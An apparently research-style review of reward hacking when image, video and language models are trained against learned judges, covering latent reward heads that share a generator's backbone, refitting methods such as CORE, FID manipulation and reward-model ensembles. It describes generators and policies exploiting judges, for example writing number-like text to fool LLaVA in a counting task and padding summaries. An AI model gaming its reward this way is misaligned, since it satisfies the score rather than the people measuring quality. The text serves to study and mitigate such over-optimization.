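Su and colleagues tested training without the supervised loss on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Their reward head takes features from block 8 of the generator's own backbone, combines them across all positions into one vector, and converts that vector into a score between 0 and 1. They trained the head on preference pairs, then froze it while training the generator.

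The reward reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur by update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

With the supervised loss, the damage was slower:

| Update | Reward during training | Moving videos | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Score of real videos | Score of generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1% | 67.9 | 96.4 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
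| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2% | 67.1 | 97.0 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8% | 64.2 | 97.6 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

Imaging quality is an automatic estimate of how good single frames look. Subject consistency measures how similar the subject looks from frame to frame, so it rises when videos stop moving. The reward's rise is less certain than the loss of motion, because the paper's plot of training with the supervised loss shows no clear upward trend in reward over 2,500 updates.

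In a separate run with a fixed judge, which the paper uses to compare methods, imaging quality had fallen to 60.0 by update 500, but the share of moving videos had hardly changed (67.1% in one table and 68.1% in another). In the run above, imaging quality was still 67.1 at update 500, but motion had already dropped. Training against the same kind of judge can thus damage different qualities in different runs, which makes it hard to attribute the damage to one particular blind spot.

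### Videos outside the judge's training data

Su and colleagues conclude that the generator's videos had left the region where the judge was trained to score. To check this, they compared real and generated videos using the reward head's input features. Only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbors came from the other group, whereas the share would have been about half if the two groups had been equally large and fully mixed.

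The real videos covered the full range of scores. The generated ones clustered beyond the high-scoring end of that range, where the head had no training examples and gave scores of around 0.9. The head had apparently learned which direction in feature space meant "better" and extrapolated far beyond its training data. The generated videos also grew more alike: the ratio of the distance between neighboring generated videos to that between neighboring real ones fell from 1.16 at the start to 0.74 by update 1,000.

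They suggest that three properties of latent judges make this happen quickly. The codes are continuous, so tiny changes can move the score. There is no decoder between the generator and the judge. The gradient passes through only one denoising step.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the inherited blind spot, in which the shared features cannot distinguish the damaged videos from good ones. It is weaker evidence about any particular flaw, because features can separate two groups of videos by brightness or subject and still fail to capture a faint grid. The paper also gives no neighbor figure for the generator before training, when its videos already outscored real ones, so part of the separation may predate training.

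A more direct test would use pairs of videos that differ in one respect. An experimenter could add the grid to a clean video, or repeat one frame of a moving video for its whole length, and compare the scores of the two versions. The judge would be rewarding the flaw if the damaged version scored higher, and blind to it if the scores matched.

Judges that do not share the generator's backbone also cause declines in video quality. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that training against PickScore soon pushed quality far below its starting level, while training against VideoAlign improved the videos at first and then gradually made them worse. This kind of failure therefore does not require a shared backbone, although sharing one may speed it up.

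### Whether a fixed reward stays fixed

When the judge reads the generator's live backbone, freezing the reward head does not freeze the reward. Let x be the video, E the shared layers, h the frozen head and θ the generator's parameters. The score is

s(θ) = h( E_θ( x_θ ) )

The shared parameters determine both the video and the features that represent it, so an update can raise the score by changing the video or by changing how the backbone represents the same video. Suppose a single feature equals θ times the amount of motion, and the head outputs it as the score. Raising θ from 1 to 1.2 then raises every score by 20%, even if no video changes. The ceiling on undetected changes therefore doesn't apply across a run that updates these parameters.

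Su and colleagues describe the backbone as shared and the judge as frozen, but they do not make clear whether the fixed-judge runs used the layers being trained or a saved copy. The scores of real videos fell slightly, from 0.551 to 0.540, while those of generated videos rose from 0.666 to 0.781. If the runs used the layers being trained, those layers had not simply learned to raise every score, but they could still have learned to inflate the scores of generated videos alone. Scoring the same saved videos with the original backbone would show whether they had.

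PRFL avoids the problem because its judge is a separate, fine-tuned copy of the generator's first blocks. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) shares more than PRFL does. It has no reward head and derives the reward by comparing the generator's own prediction error with a reference model's.

### Which layers the judge reads

Su and colleagues also built judges on four different blocks and trained a generator against each. The second column shows the number of updates before the share of videos that moved fell below 30%.

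| Block | Updates before motion was lost | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Correlation with imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 420 | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 850 | 76.4% | 0.54 |
| 12 | 510 | 74.1% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 290 | 71.6% | 0.37 |

Block 8 was best on every measure, but the generator eventually lost most of its motion with all four judges. More accurate judges did not always last longer, since the judge on block 16 predicted preferences better than the one on block 4 but failed sooner. Even on block 8, the score explained only about 29% of the variation in imaging quality (the square of their 0.54 correlation), so the two could still diverge considerably.

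The best depth differed in other experiments. Mi and colleagues found that depth made no difference between 8 and 40 blocks when the blocks were frozen. When they fine-tuned the blocks, accuracy peaked at 85.5% with the first 16 and fell to 83.3% with all 40. *Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) used the same small version of Wan2.1 as Su and colleagues. At medium noise, its judge's accuracy was 69.3% with 5 blocks, 73.4% with 12 and 74.1% with 15. Very early blocks seem to be a poor choice, but the best depth beyond them probably depends on the training data and the reward head.

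How the head combines features can matter more than depth. When Wu and colleagues replaced a learned weighting of positions with a plain average, accuracy on clean videos fell from 72.9% to 65.2%. Both heads used the same backbone, so the averaging head was failing to use information that the backbone had kept.

### Refitting the judge as the generator changes

Su and colleagues propose a remedy, CORE, which keeps retraining the reward head on the generator's latest videos. In each round, CORE updates the head ten times, using a newly generated video each time, and then updates the generator once.

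Let p be the head's raw score for a preferred real video, n its score for a less-preferred real video, and g its score for a generated one. The head minimizes

log(1 + e^(g − p)) + ½ · log(1 + e^(n − p))

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. The first trains the head to rank the generated video below the preferred real one. With this term alone, the head could rely on any trace that marks a video as generated, whether or not people would notice it. The second term trains the head to keep distinguishing good real videos from poor ones.

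The generator then minimizes

max(0, p − g) + λ · (1 − e^(−d²/2w²)) + supervised loss

where d is the distance between the features of the generated video and those of the preferred real video for the same prompt, w sets how quickly the second term grows with that distance, and λ is its weight. The first term is a relative target. It stops pushing as soon as the generated video scores as well as the real one, which happened on 44% of the generator's updates. An earlier version had aimed for a fixed score of 0.9. The refitted head gave both kinds of video about 0.55, so the generator never reached that target and the loss never stopped pushing. The second term is a feature anchor, which pulls the generated video's features toward the real video's.

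The generator's total VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92, and its VBench-2.0 score from 56.3 to 58.0. Training took about two hours on four H100 GPUs. Training the head at two noise levels at once raised the VBench score to 85.17 but made training 2.3 times as long.

Refitting alone did not prevent collapse. Su and colleagues tested it with the fixed target of 0.9 and no feature anchor. At the lower of two learning rates, the share of moving videos fell from 89.7% at step 300 to 19.4% at step 750. At the higher rate, it fell from 83.7% at step 350 to 16.7% at step 450. Preference pairs chosen for motion did not help much either. When training resumed from step 300 with such pairs, the share fell to 47.2% by step 400, or to 58.3% when the researchers averaged the generator's weights over recent updates.

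They then compared objectives from a common starting point, with the head refitted in every case:

| Generator's objective | Moving videos | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator, for comparison | 68.1% | 67.9 |
| Fixed target | 56.9% | 64.1 |
| Relative target | 69.4% | 65.9 |
| Relative target and feature anchor, λ = 0.05 | 81.9% | 61.2 |
| Relative target and feature anchor, λ = 0.03 | 84.7% | 61.5 |

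The relative target preserved motion, and the feature anchor increased it but lowered picture quality. Subjects also changed more from frame to frame in the moving videos.

The size of CORE's benefit is uncertain because these figures, from the paper's appendix, don't match its main comparison. In the main comparison, 86.7% of CORE's videos show motion, their imaging quality is 64.4, and their average over six VBench measures is 84.1, compared with an average of 81.4 for the untrained generator. The two appendix runs average 81.0 and 81.4 on the same six measures, so neither improves on the untrained generator.

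The runs were also short: according to the appendix, the full method updated the generator only about 200 times. The slower of the two runs that later collapsed also looked healthy at that point, with 77.8% moving videos and an imaging quality of 65.6. CORE may well be more stable, but showing that would require a run at least as long as the ones that failed.

### What refitting shows about the encoder

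Retraining only the head resembles the test for lost information, because the refitted head can learn to score the damaged videos lower only if the shared layers kept some sign of the damage. But CORE also changed the generator's objective while refitting the head, and it needed the relative target and feature anchor to preserve motion in the videos. CORE's success is therefore weak evidence about what the encoder had kept.

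By the end of training, the head could hardly distinguish generated videos from real ones. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had stayed close to real data. But if the backbone is updated during training, the shared layers could instead have lost some of their ability to tell the two apart. The feature anchor rewards the generator for making the features of generated and real videos alike, and the generator can do this by changing the representation as well as the videos.

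The drop in imaging quality fits either reading. Even among videos that did not move, imaging quality fell from 70.4 to 66.2. Su and colleagues think the generator was copying the look of its low-resolution training videos. If those videos have about the same imaging quality as the generator's output, there was no quality difference for the head to detect. If they look clearly better, the head was missing a difference that an automatic measure could detect. Measuring the training videos would be an easy way to find out, and training a new head on the unmodified backbone would help determine whether the live backbone had lost information.

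The refitted head also isn't trained directly on the last stage of generation. CORE scores videos at noise levels between 200 and 800 on a scale of 1,000, while fine texture forms mostly below 200. A loss of texture could therefore go uncorrected even if the encoder keeps every detail of a clean code.

### Freezing the judge's backbone or fine-tuning it

Wu and colleagues compared two judges built from the same 1.3-billion-parameter generator, one with a frozen backbone and a trained head, and the other fine-tuned in full. They then trained the generator against each judge, mixing in stored data to limit over-optimization.

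| Judge's backbone | Accuracy on familiar kinds of video | Accuracy on another benchmark | Generator's VBench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 77.9% | 72.9% | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.4% | 63.2% | 68.3 |

The generator scored 78.9 before training, so training against the frozen judge improved it slightly, while training against the fine-tuned judge made it much worse. The fine-tuned judge led the generator to produce blurry, washed-out videos, although the training curves looked stable in both runs. A developer who chose the judge with the higher accuracy on familiar videos would have picked the fine-tuned one.

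This result counts against the theory that sharing a representation causes the damage. The frozen judge kept the generator's original representation exactly, yet it did better than the fine-tuned judge, which moved away from it. The gap on the second benchmark suggests that fine-tuning made the judge less reliable on unfamiliar videos, which matches Su and colleagues' diagnosis. But the paper reports only one training run per judge, and Mi and colleagues got good results with a fine-tuned judge, using a larger model and a supervised loss on every other update.

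### Bringing in other evidence

CORE's head learns about new videos only by comparing them with real ones. An earlier latent video judge, described in *Reinforcement Learning*, is a separate network with fewer than a million parameters that learns from an outside pixel judge, such as HPSv2. As the generator trains, the latent judge keeps learning to predict the scores the pixel judge gives to decoded frames of real and newly generated videos. If the generator starts producing new kinds of video, the pixel judge can give them low scores, and the latent judge can learn from those scores.

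The pixel judge only has to produce scores, so no gradient has to pass through it. Scoring one video this way takes about 6 GB of memory, compared with more than 90 GB with gradients. The latent judge still misses whatever HPSv2 misses. Adding the latent judge to the rest of the training method raised the VBench score from 80.7 to 82.6. People preferred the resulting videos to the much slower original generator's only 51.1% of the time, but favored their visual quality 58.4% of the time.

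Other methods train the judge as an opponent that learns to tell generated outputs from real ones. *SHIFT* (2026) does this for video and adds supervised training. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) warns that updating both networks together can make learning unstable. Its method starts with one opponent update for every five policy updates, while CORE makes ten head updates for every generator update, so there is no agreed rate for refitting. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports less over-optimization with an adversarial reward for images, but training with PickScore still tended to reduce image quality.

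Zhong and colleagues instead add a second judge, a pixel judge that scores the decoded video. Their latent judge starts from some of the generator's layers and scores each denoising step. For each judge, they calculate how many standard deviations a video scores above or below the average for a group of videos made from the same prompt, then add the two results. A video one standard deviation above average on the latent judge and two below on the pixel judge gets −1, so training makes it less likely. This is close to the pixel-space check that DiNa-LRM's developers proposed. Zhong and colleagues report better benchmark results and 1.66 times faster training, but these results are for the whole method, so they do not establish which flaws the pixel judge caught.

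## Image generators trained against judges with a separate encoder

Image generators also develop flaws when the judge scores finished pictures with its own encoder. Some of these flaws, such as a drift toward illustration, resemble those that appeared under judges that shared the generator's representation. A shared representation is therefore not necessary for these flaws, although it could still make them worse.

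### One generator, several rewards

The broadest study of these flaws is *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave it about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning under each of four rewards:

- HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images.
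- GDino uses an object detector to check that the picture contains what the prompt asks for.
- ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- The fourth reward combines HPS and GDino.

Training on each reward mostly improved that reward's own score and closely related ones. Training on GDino or ORM lowered HPS and an automatic measure of beauty. Training on HPS raised both, but it lowered the scores for depicting the requested objects correctly, and that run's measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

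Generators trained against HPS produced oversaturated colors, while those trained against GDino and ORM produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a similar split, in which preference rewards push generators toward recurring styles and colors, while checkable goals cause more severe damage that can start very early in training.

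Under all four rewards, the generator also made structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Whether the artifacts grew

The researchers attribute these errors to training on the rewards, but they did not count artifacts before and after training. The score from their own artifact detector, ArtifactReward, did not improve meaningfully under any of the four rewards. This is consistent with artifacts that existed before training and were not removed by it.

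The results are mixed when GPT-4o rates realism. The table shows its ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without ArtifactReward as an additional reward. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

| Reward | 1B: alone | 1B: with ArtifactReward | 7B: alone | 7B: with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
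| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

Every reward made the small model's pictures more realistic. Realism fell only when the large model was trained with HPS or GDino alone. Training it with both rewards raised realism slightly above its starting level, but the pictures still had oversaturated colors and structural errors.

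### What the rewards failed to penalize

To find out why the errors persisted, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts.

| Judge | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
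| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

GDino and ORM gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, so they had a blind spot in the strict sense. In one pair showing shoes and a chair, GDino gave both pictures 0.4 and ORM gave both 1.0. HPS never tied but favored the better picture only slightly more often than chance, so its scores depended on other differences between the pictures. Neither pattern rewards artifacts on average. By contrast, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA favored the flawed picture more often than chance would easily explain, so training on them might encourage such errors.

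These judges do not score Janus-Pro's internal representation, so their failures cannot come from using the generator's own features. They could still have learned from similar images and preferences.

### A reward for artifact-free pictures

ArtifactReward uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its weights. The researchers started with a simple question about whether a picture contained unrealistic artifacts. They tested the question on about 200 labeled pictures, had a language model revise it based on the mistakes, and kept the best versions for the next round. One final version covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic effects.

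The reward is the probability of the answer "no", relative to "yes" and "no" together:

R = p(no) / ( p(no) + p(yes) )

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

With ties counted as half correct, ArtifactReward ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. That figure may be too high, because the paper does not clearly separate the pictures used for tuning from those used for testing. The result still suggests that Qwen's encoder had kept the information needed to detect many of these artifacts, since only the question changed.

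Adding ArtifactReward raised the realism rating in all ten comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.19. The beauty rating often fell, probably because the colors became less vivid. When ArtifactReward was added to HPS for the small model, beauty fell from 0.612 to 0.547. On a second benchmark, scored by two fine-tuned models, adding it to HPS raised the small model's perceptual quality from 0.424 to 0.446, but adding it to HPS and GDino together raised it only from 0.448 to 0.449. All these ratings come from other models, so a human count of artifacts would be stronger evidence that the pictures improved.

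### The counting experiment

Black, Janner and colleagues saw a more inventive failure in an earlier experiment, in which they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to follow prompts more closely (*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). LLaVA, a vision-language model, briefly described each generated picture, and the reward measured how close the description was in meaning to the prompt.

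When prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing that many. One picture had the text "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA interpreted the text as the requested number, so the picture earned a high reward.

LLaVA detected the writing but gave it too much weight, and gave too little to the number of turtles. Counting is also one of the weaknesses that CLIP-blind pairs reveal, so the encoder may have contributed.

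The generator and the judge were only partly separate. LLaVA's image encoder comes from the CLIP model ViT-L/14, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The model card for CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1* says that the same CLIP model's text encoder processes the prompts. CompVis, which made the generator, built version 1.4 from version 1.1 through a series of checkpoints.

CLIP's text and image encoders are trained together to give a picture and its caption similar representations, which might have made written words an especially easy way to earn reward. But the two encoders have different weights and process different inputs, and the generator draws pictures with a denoising network and an autoencoder that are not part of CLIP. The generator and judge were therefore connected through CLIP on the language side but did not share an image encoder. Repeating the experiment with a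 judge that has no CLIP components would show whether that connection matters.

### Drift and noise without a shared encoder

Black and colleagues also used the same LLaVA reward to train the generator on prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify this style. Rewarding beauty, as scored by a simple predictor that takes CLIP features as input, turned photographs into drawings. DiNa-LRM's long run led to a similar drift, so a judge can cause this drift without sharing the generator's latent space.

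Black and colleagues suggest two explanations for the cartoons. Pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly have been cartoons in the generator's original training data, so training it to show the activities also made the cartoon style more common. Alternatively, LLaVA may describe simple cartoons more accurately than photographs. The first explanation would apply to any judge that rewards the right activity, whatever its encoder.

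They also tried a reward with no learned encoder, the size of the picture's JPEG file. Training for larger files first added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, and eventually nothing recognizable remained. This reward had no errors for the generator to exploit, since noise does make a larger file, but it did not measure what the picture showed.

### Features shared with the evaluation

A separate judge can also share features with the measure that researchers use to check it, which makes the check less informative. FID, the most common measure of image generators, has this problem. It passes real and generated pictures through Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and compares 2,048 features:

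FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Here μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance, with r for real pictures and g for generated ones. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The features are one step away from the class scores, so they mainly reflect what helps sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

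Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* how far FID can fall without better pictures. They generated 250,000 pictures with an existing generator, StyleGAN2. Without changing the generator, they adjusted the probability of selecting each picture to minimize FID, then drew 50,000 pictures using these probabilities.

For faces, FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, while the same distance computed with CLIP's features fell by only 4%. The selected pictures showed no clear improvement. For pictures of places, FID fell by 72% and the CLIP distance by 11%. ImageNet has no class for faces, and FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face, which often held objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

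The researchers then compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, which trains against a discriminator that uses EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. The two generators had similar FID scores, but Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted. People in an earlier study had also rated its faces lower, and it also scored worse on CLIP distance.

EfficientNet and Inception are different networks with separate weights, but both learned to recognize ImageNet's classes. Training against one probably improved features that the other measures, without improving the faces as much. The generators also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. It still suggests that separate weights alone are a weak safeguard, as they were between versions of CLIP.

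### Training on feature distances

Until recently, FID was impractical as a training target because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of images. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) solved this by keeping running statistics from many earlier batches and computing gradients only for the current 1,024 images. They could then train a generator with a loss computed on the features of any fixed encoder.

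The table gives results for a small generator that produces pixels directly. The last two columns show each distance divided by the distance for real held-out photographs, so a value of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as the held-out ones are. The six encoders include Inception and CLIP.

| Encoders used in training | FID | CLIP distance | Average over six encoders |
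|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The version trained on Inception had a lower (better) FID than real held-out photographs, which score 1.68. But its pictures did not look the best, and versions trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure despite a much higher FID.

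Fixed encoders still helped overall. In a human study, people preferred generators trained on the three-encoder combination to the original generators in all three families tested. Optimizing against a fixed representation therefore need not ruin pictures, at least in runs of this length.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found clearer damage. They froze the same small generator and searched for a single noise pattern that lowered FID when added to its pictures. The pattern was plainly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. In another generator trained on Inception's features, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%.

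Both generators work directly in pixels, so they have no autoencoder for Inception to share. Their results are therefore good evidence that fine, visible artifacts can improve the score from a judge with an entirely separate encoder. The paper calls the noise pattern a "blind direction", but FID would not have changed if Inception were invariant to the pattern. Instead, FID improved when it should have worsened.

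Their remedy adds another encoder that keeps learning to separate real pictures from generated ones as the generator trains. CORE refits only a reward head on the generator's features, while this method updates the encoder itself, so it can recover details the encoder previously discarded. The researchers also rescale the features. Otherwise the encoder could increase the distance without finding any new difference, for example by doubling every feature, which quadruples the distance.

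On the small generator JiT-B, the method reduced the average distance for three encoders not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. The best version of the added encoder started from Inception, whose fixed features had been easy to exploit. Letting this added copy of Inception learn improved every measure, while freezing it made every measure worse. The judge's ability to adapt therefore mattered more here than its starting encoder.

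### Causes outside the encoder

Some artifacts may come from the training procedure. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video generators, describes work that traces noisy pictures to the sampler, which carries out the denoising steps. Too much randomness in those steps leaves noise in the finished picture, and a judge may reward this noise as if it were fine texture.

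Wang and colleagues describe another cause. Many methods, like that of Zhong and colleagues, measure how many standard deviations a picture's score is from its group's average. Four pictures scoring 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 then influence training as much as four scoring 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the pictures differ only in details that barely affect the judge's score, training can amplify score differences that are mostly noise.

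Both causes could operate whether the judge shares the generator's encoder or has its own, so an experiment comparing the two kinds of judge has to use the same sampler and training method for both.

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to train the same generator once against a judge that shares its representation and once against an equally accurate judge with a separate encoder, then count the artifacts. The existing runs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of sharing. Su and colleagues trained a video generator with the judge's gradient, while the Janus-Pro run trained an image generator by reinforcement learning. The step counts are therefore little evidence that sharing speeds up the damage, even though Su and colleagues' videos developed grid patterns in far fewer updates than Janus-Pro's scores under HPS took to collapse.

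A fair test would need two judges with the same training data and the same blind spots. Equal accuracy on ordinary preference pairs does not guarantee that their blind spots match. The test would train a copy of the same generator against each judge, using only the judge's scores, because gradients might favor the judge that skips the decoder. People who don't know which judge was used could then count artifacts in pictures from both generators, taken when the two had moved equally far from their starting model. They could repeat the count for several training runs with each judge.

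## Language models trained against related and unrelated reward models

Research on language models comes closer to the comparison missing for image generators. In one large experiment, reward models that started from the same pretrained weights shared more errors than those that started from different weights. Another experiment seems to support using related reward models, because a policy learned less from reward models whose starting model had a different training history from the policy's own.

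### Twenty-five judges from five pretraining runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs at the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task, again changing only the seed, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

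Comparing reward models from the same pretraining run with reward models from different runs is a direct test of shared representations. Those from the same run begin fine-tuning with identical backbones, while those from different runs begin with different weights. The architecture, preference data and kind of pretraining text are the same in both cases. If reward models from the same run agree more, the likely reason is their shared starting representation.

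However, the policies came from outside these runs. They were the public version of T5-large for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue. The experiment therefore tests reward models that share a representation with one another, not with the policy. A reward model built from the policy's own pretraining run might inherit the policy's gaps in the same way, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

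The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the judges learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and in the second, from human preferences between replies from a helpful assistant. In the third, they learned to check whether a summary of a news article was consistent with the article.

The 25 judges for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. The largest ones ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

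### Selecting outputs with one judge and scoring them with another

The differences appeared under best-of-n selection, in which a judge keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs. The 3-billion-parameter judges gave Reddit summaries an average of 0.67 points. When one judge chose the best of 64, its choices averaged 2.88 by its own scores, 2.63 by those of judges from the same pretraining run and 2.35 by those of judges from other runs. The improvement measured by judges from the same run was therefore 89% of that measured by the choosing judge, compared with 76% for judges from other runs.

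Judges from the same pretraining run therefore shared some of the selecting judge's overestimate, and a held-out judge from that run would not have revealed that part. The same pattern held for all three sizes and for dialogue.

Another measure suggests that the effect is weaker in larger judges. Among the smallest judges, two from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of 64 in 59% of cases, compared with 30% for two from different runs. Among the largest, the figures were 43% and 26%. Today's reward models are often much larger, so the experiment can't establish how much a shared pretraining run matters for them.

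### Averaging several judges

If judges make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose each of m judges has errors of the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error, as a fraction of one judge's, is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) / m

Averaging the scores of five judges leaves 40% of a single judge's error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.25, and 80% if the correlation is 0.75. Adding judges can't reduce this percentage below the correlation, so errors that all the judges share remain.

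Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The models in a fine-tuning ensemble all came from the same pretraining run, while those in a pretraining ensemble each came from a different run. They used a larger T5 reward model as the held-out judge.

With the largest reward models, the top-scoring of 64 Reddit summaries beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time when a single model did the scoring, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. For dialogue, the top-scoring of 32 responses won 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% of the time, respectively.

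The next table shows held-out scores after reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty that the researchers used for all three judge sizes. Both ensembles average their members' scores.

| Task and size of judge | Single judge | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
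| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

Pretraining ensembles did best in every row, but the two kinds of ensemble were nearly equal with the largest reward models. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the fine-tuning ensemble of the largest reward models scored slightly higher on Reddit summaries, at 2.09 compared with 2.00. These comparisons are rough, because policies trained with the same penalty can end up at different distances from where they started.

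Diversity among the reward models did not prevent over-optimization. With the smallest reward models, tripling the KL penalty raised the held-out score of the policy trained against the pretraining ensemble from −0.82 to −0.34 on Reddit summaries. Training under the weaker penalty had therefore gone past the point where it helped.

The held-out judge was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it could have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also had a large PaLM 2 model compare answers without training it on those preferences. It too preferred answers from policies trained with ensembles over those trained with single judges, but in reinforcement learning its ratings showed more cases than the held-out judge's where answers got worse as the policy moved away from its starting point. A separate pretraining run is therefore not enough to make a held-out judge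 independent.

Bai and colleagues trained a policy with one reward model and measured it with another, using separate halves of the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were built on models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the damage from optimizing against the first.

### Flaws that every ensemble kept

Using the 770-million-parameter judges, the researchers then looked for habits that policies had learned in training and found five that pretraining ensembles did not prevent.

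In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half under three of the five judges and under the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less useful. Ensembles helped little on the news task, probably because every judge rewarded the same easy strategy.

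Shared starting weights cannot explain these habits, because each reward model in a pretraining ensemble started from different weights. The preference data explain some of them, since people slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and ones that copied more, and training amplified both tendencies. Lists are harder to explain, because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

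Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ usefully for outputs of similar quality, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction for outputs far from the models' training data. None of the five habits is a blind spot in the strict sense. Length, lists and copying all affected the scores, but the reward models scored them wrongly.

According to the paper, later methods reduced the compute that ensembles need, either by using LoRA or by averaging the weights of several models. These methods all start from a single pretraining run, so they lose the diversity between pretraining runs that helped most in these experiments. Reward models from different model families are more diverse, but Fein and colleagues found that even these share errors, such as favoring wrong answers stated with confidence.

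### Reward models from a different line

*RewardBench 2* recommends building the reward model from the same lineage as the policy. Its researchers used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train one policy against 17 reward models. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on example answers. It averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before the PPO training.

The table covers the seven reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate on unaltered preferences. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of preference pairs. For the best-of-16 column, each reward model chose among 16 answers that the untrained policy gave to each question from seven benchmarks, so that column is not comparable with the last column. Where two reward models had the same recipe, the table lists both, always in the same order.

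| Reward model built on | Preference data | Reward model's benchmark score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |

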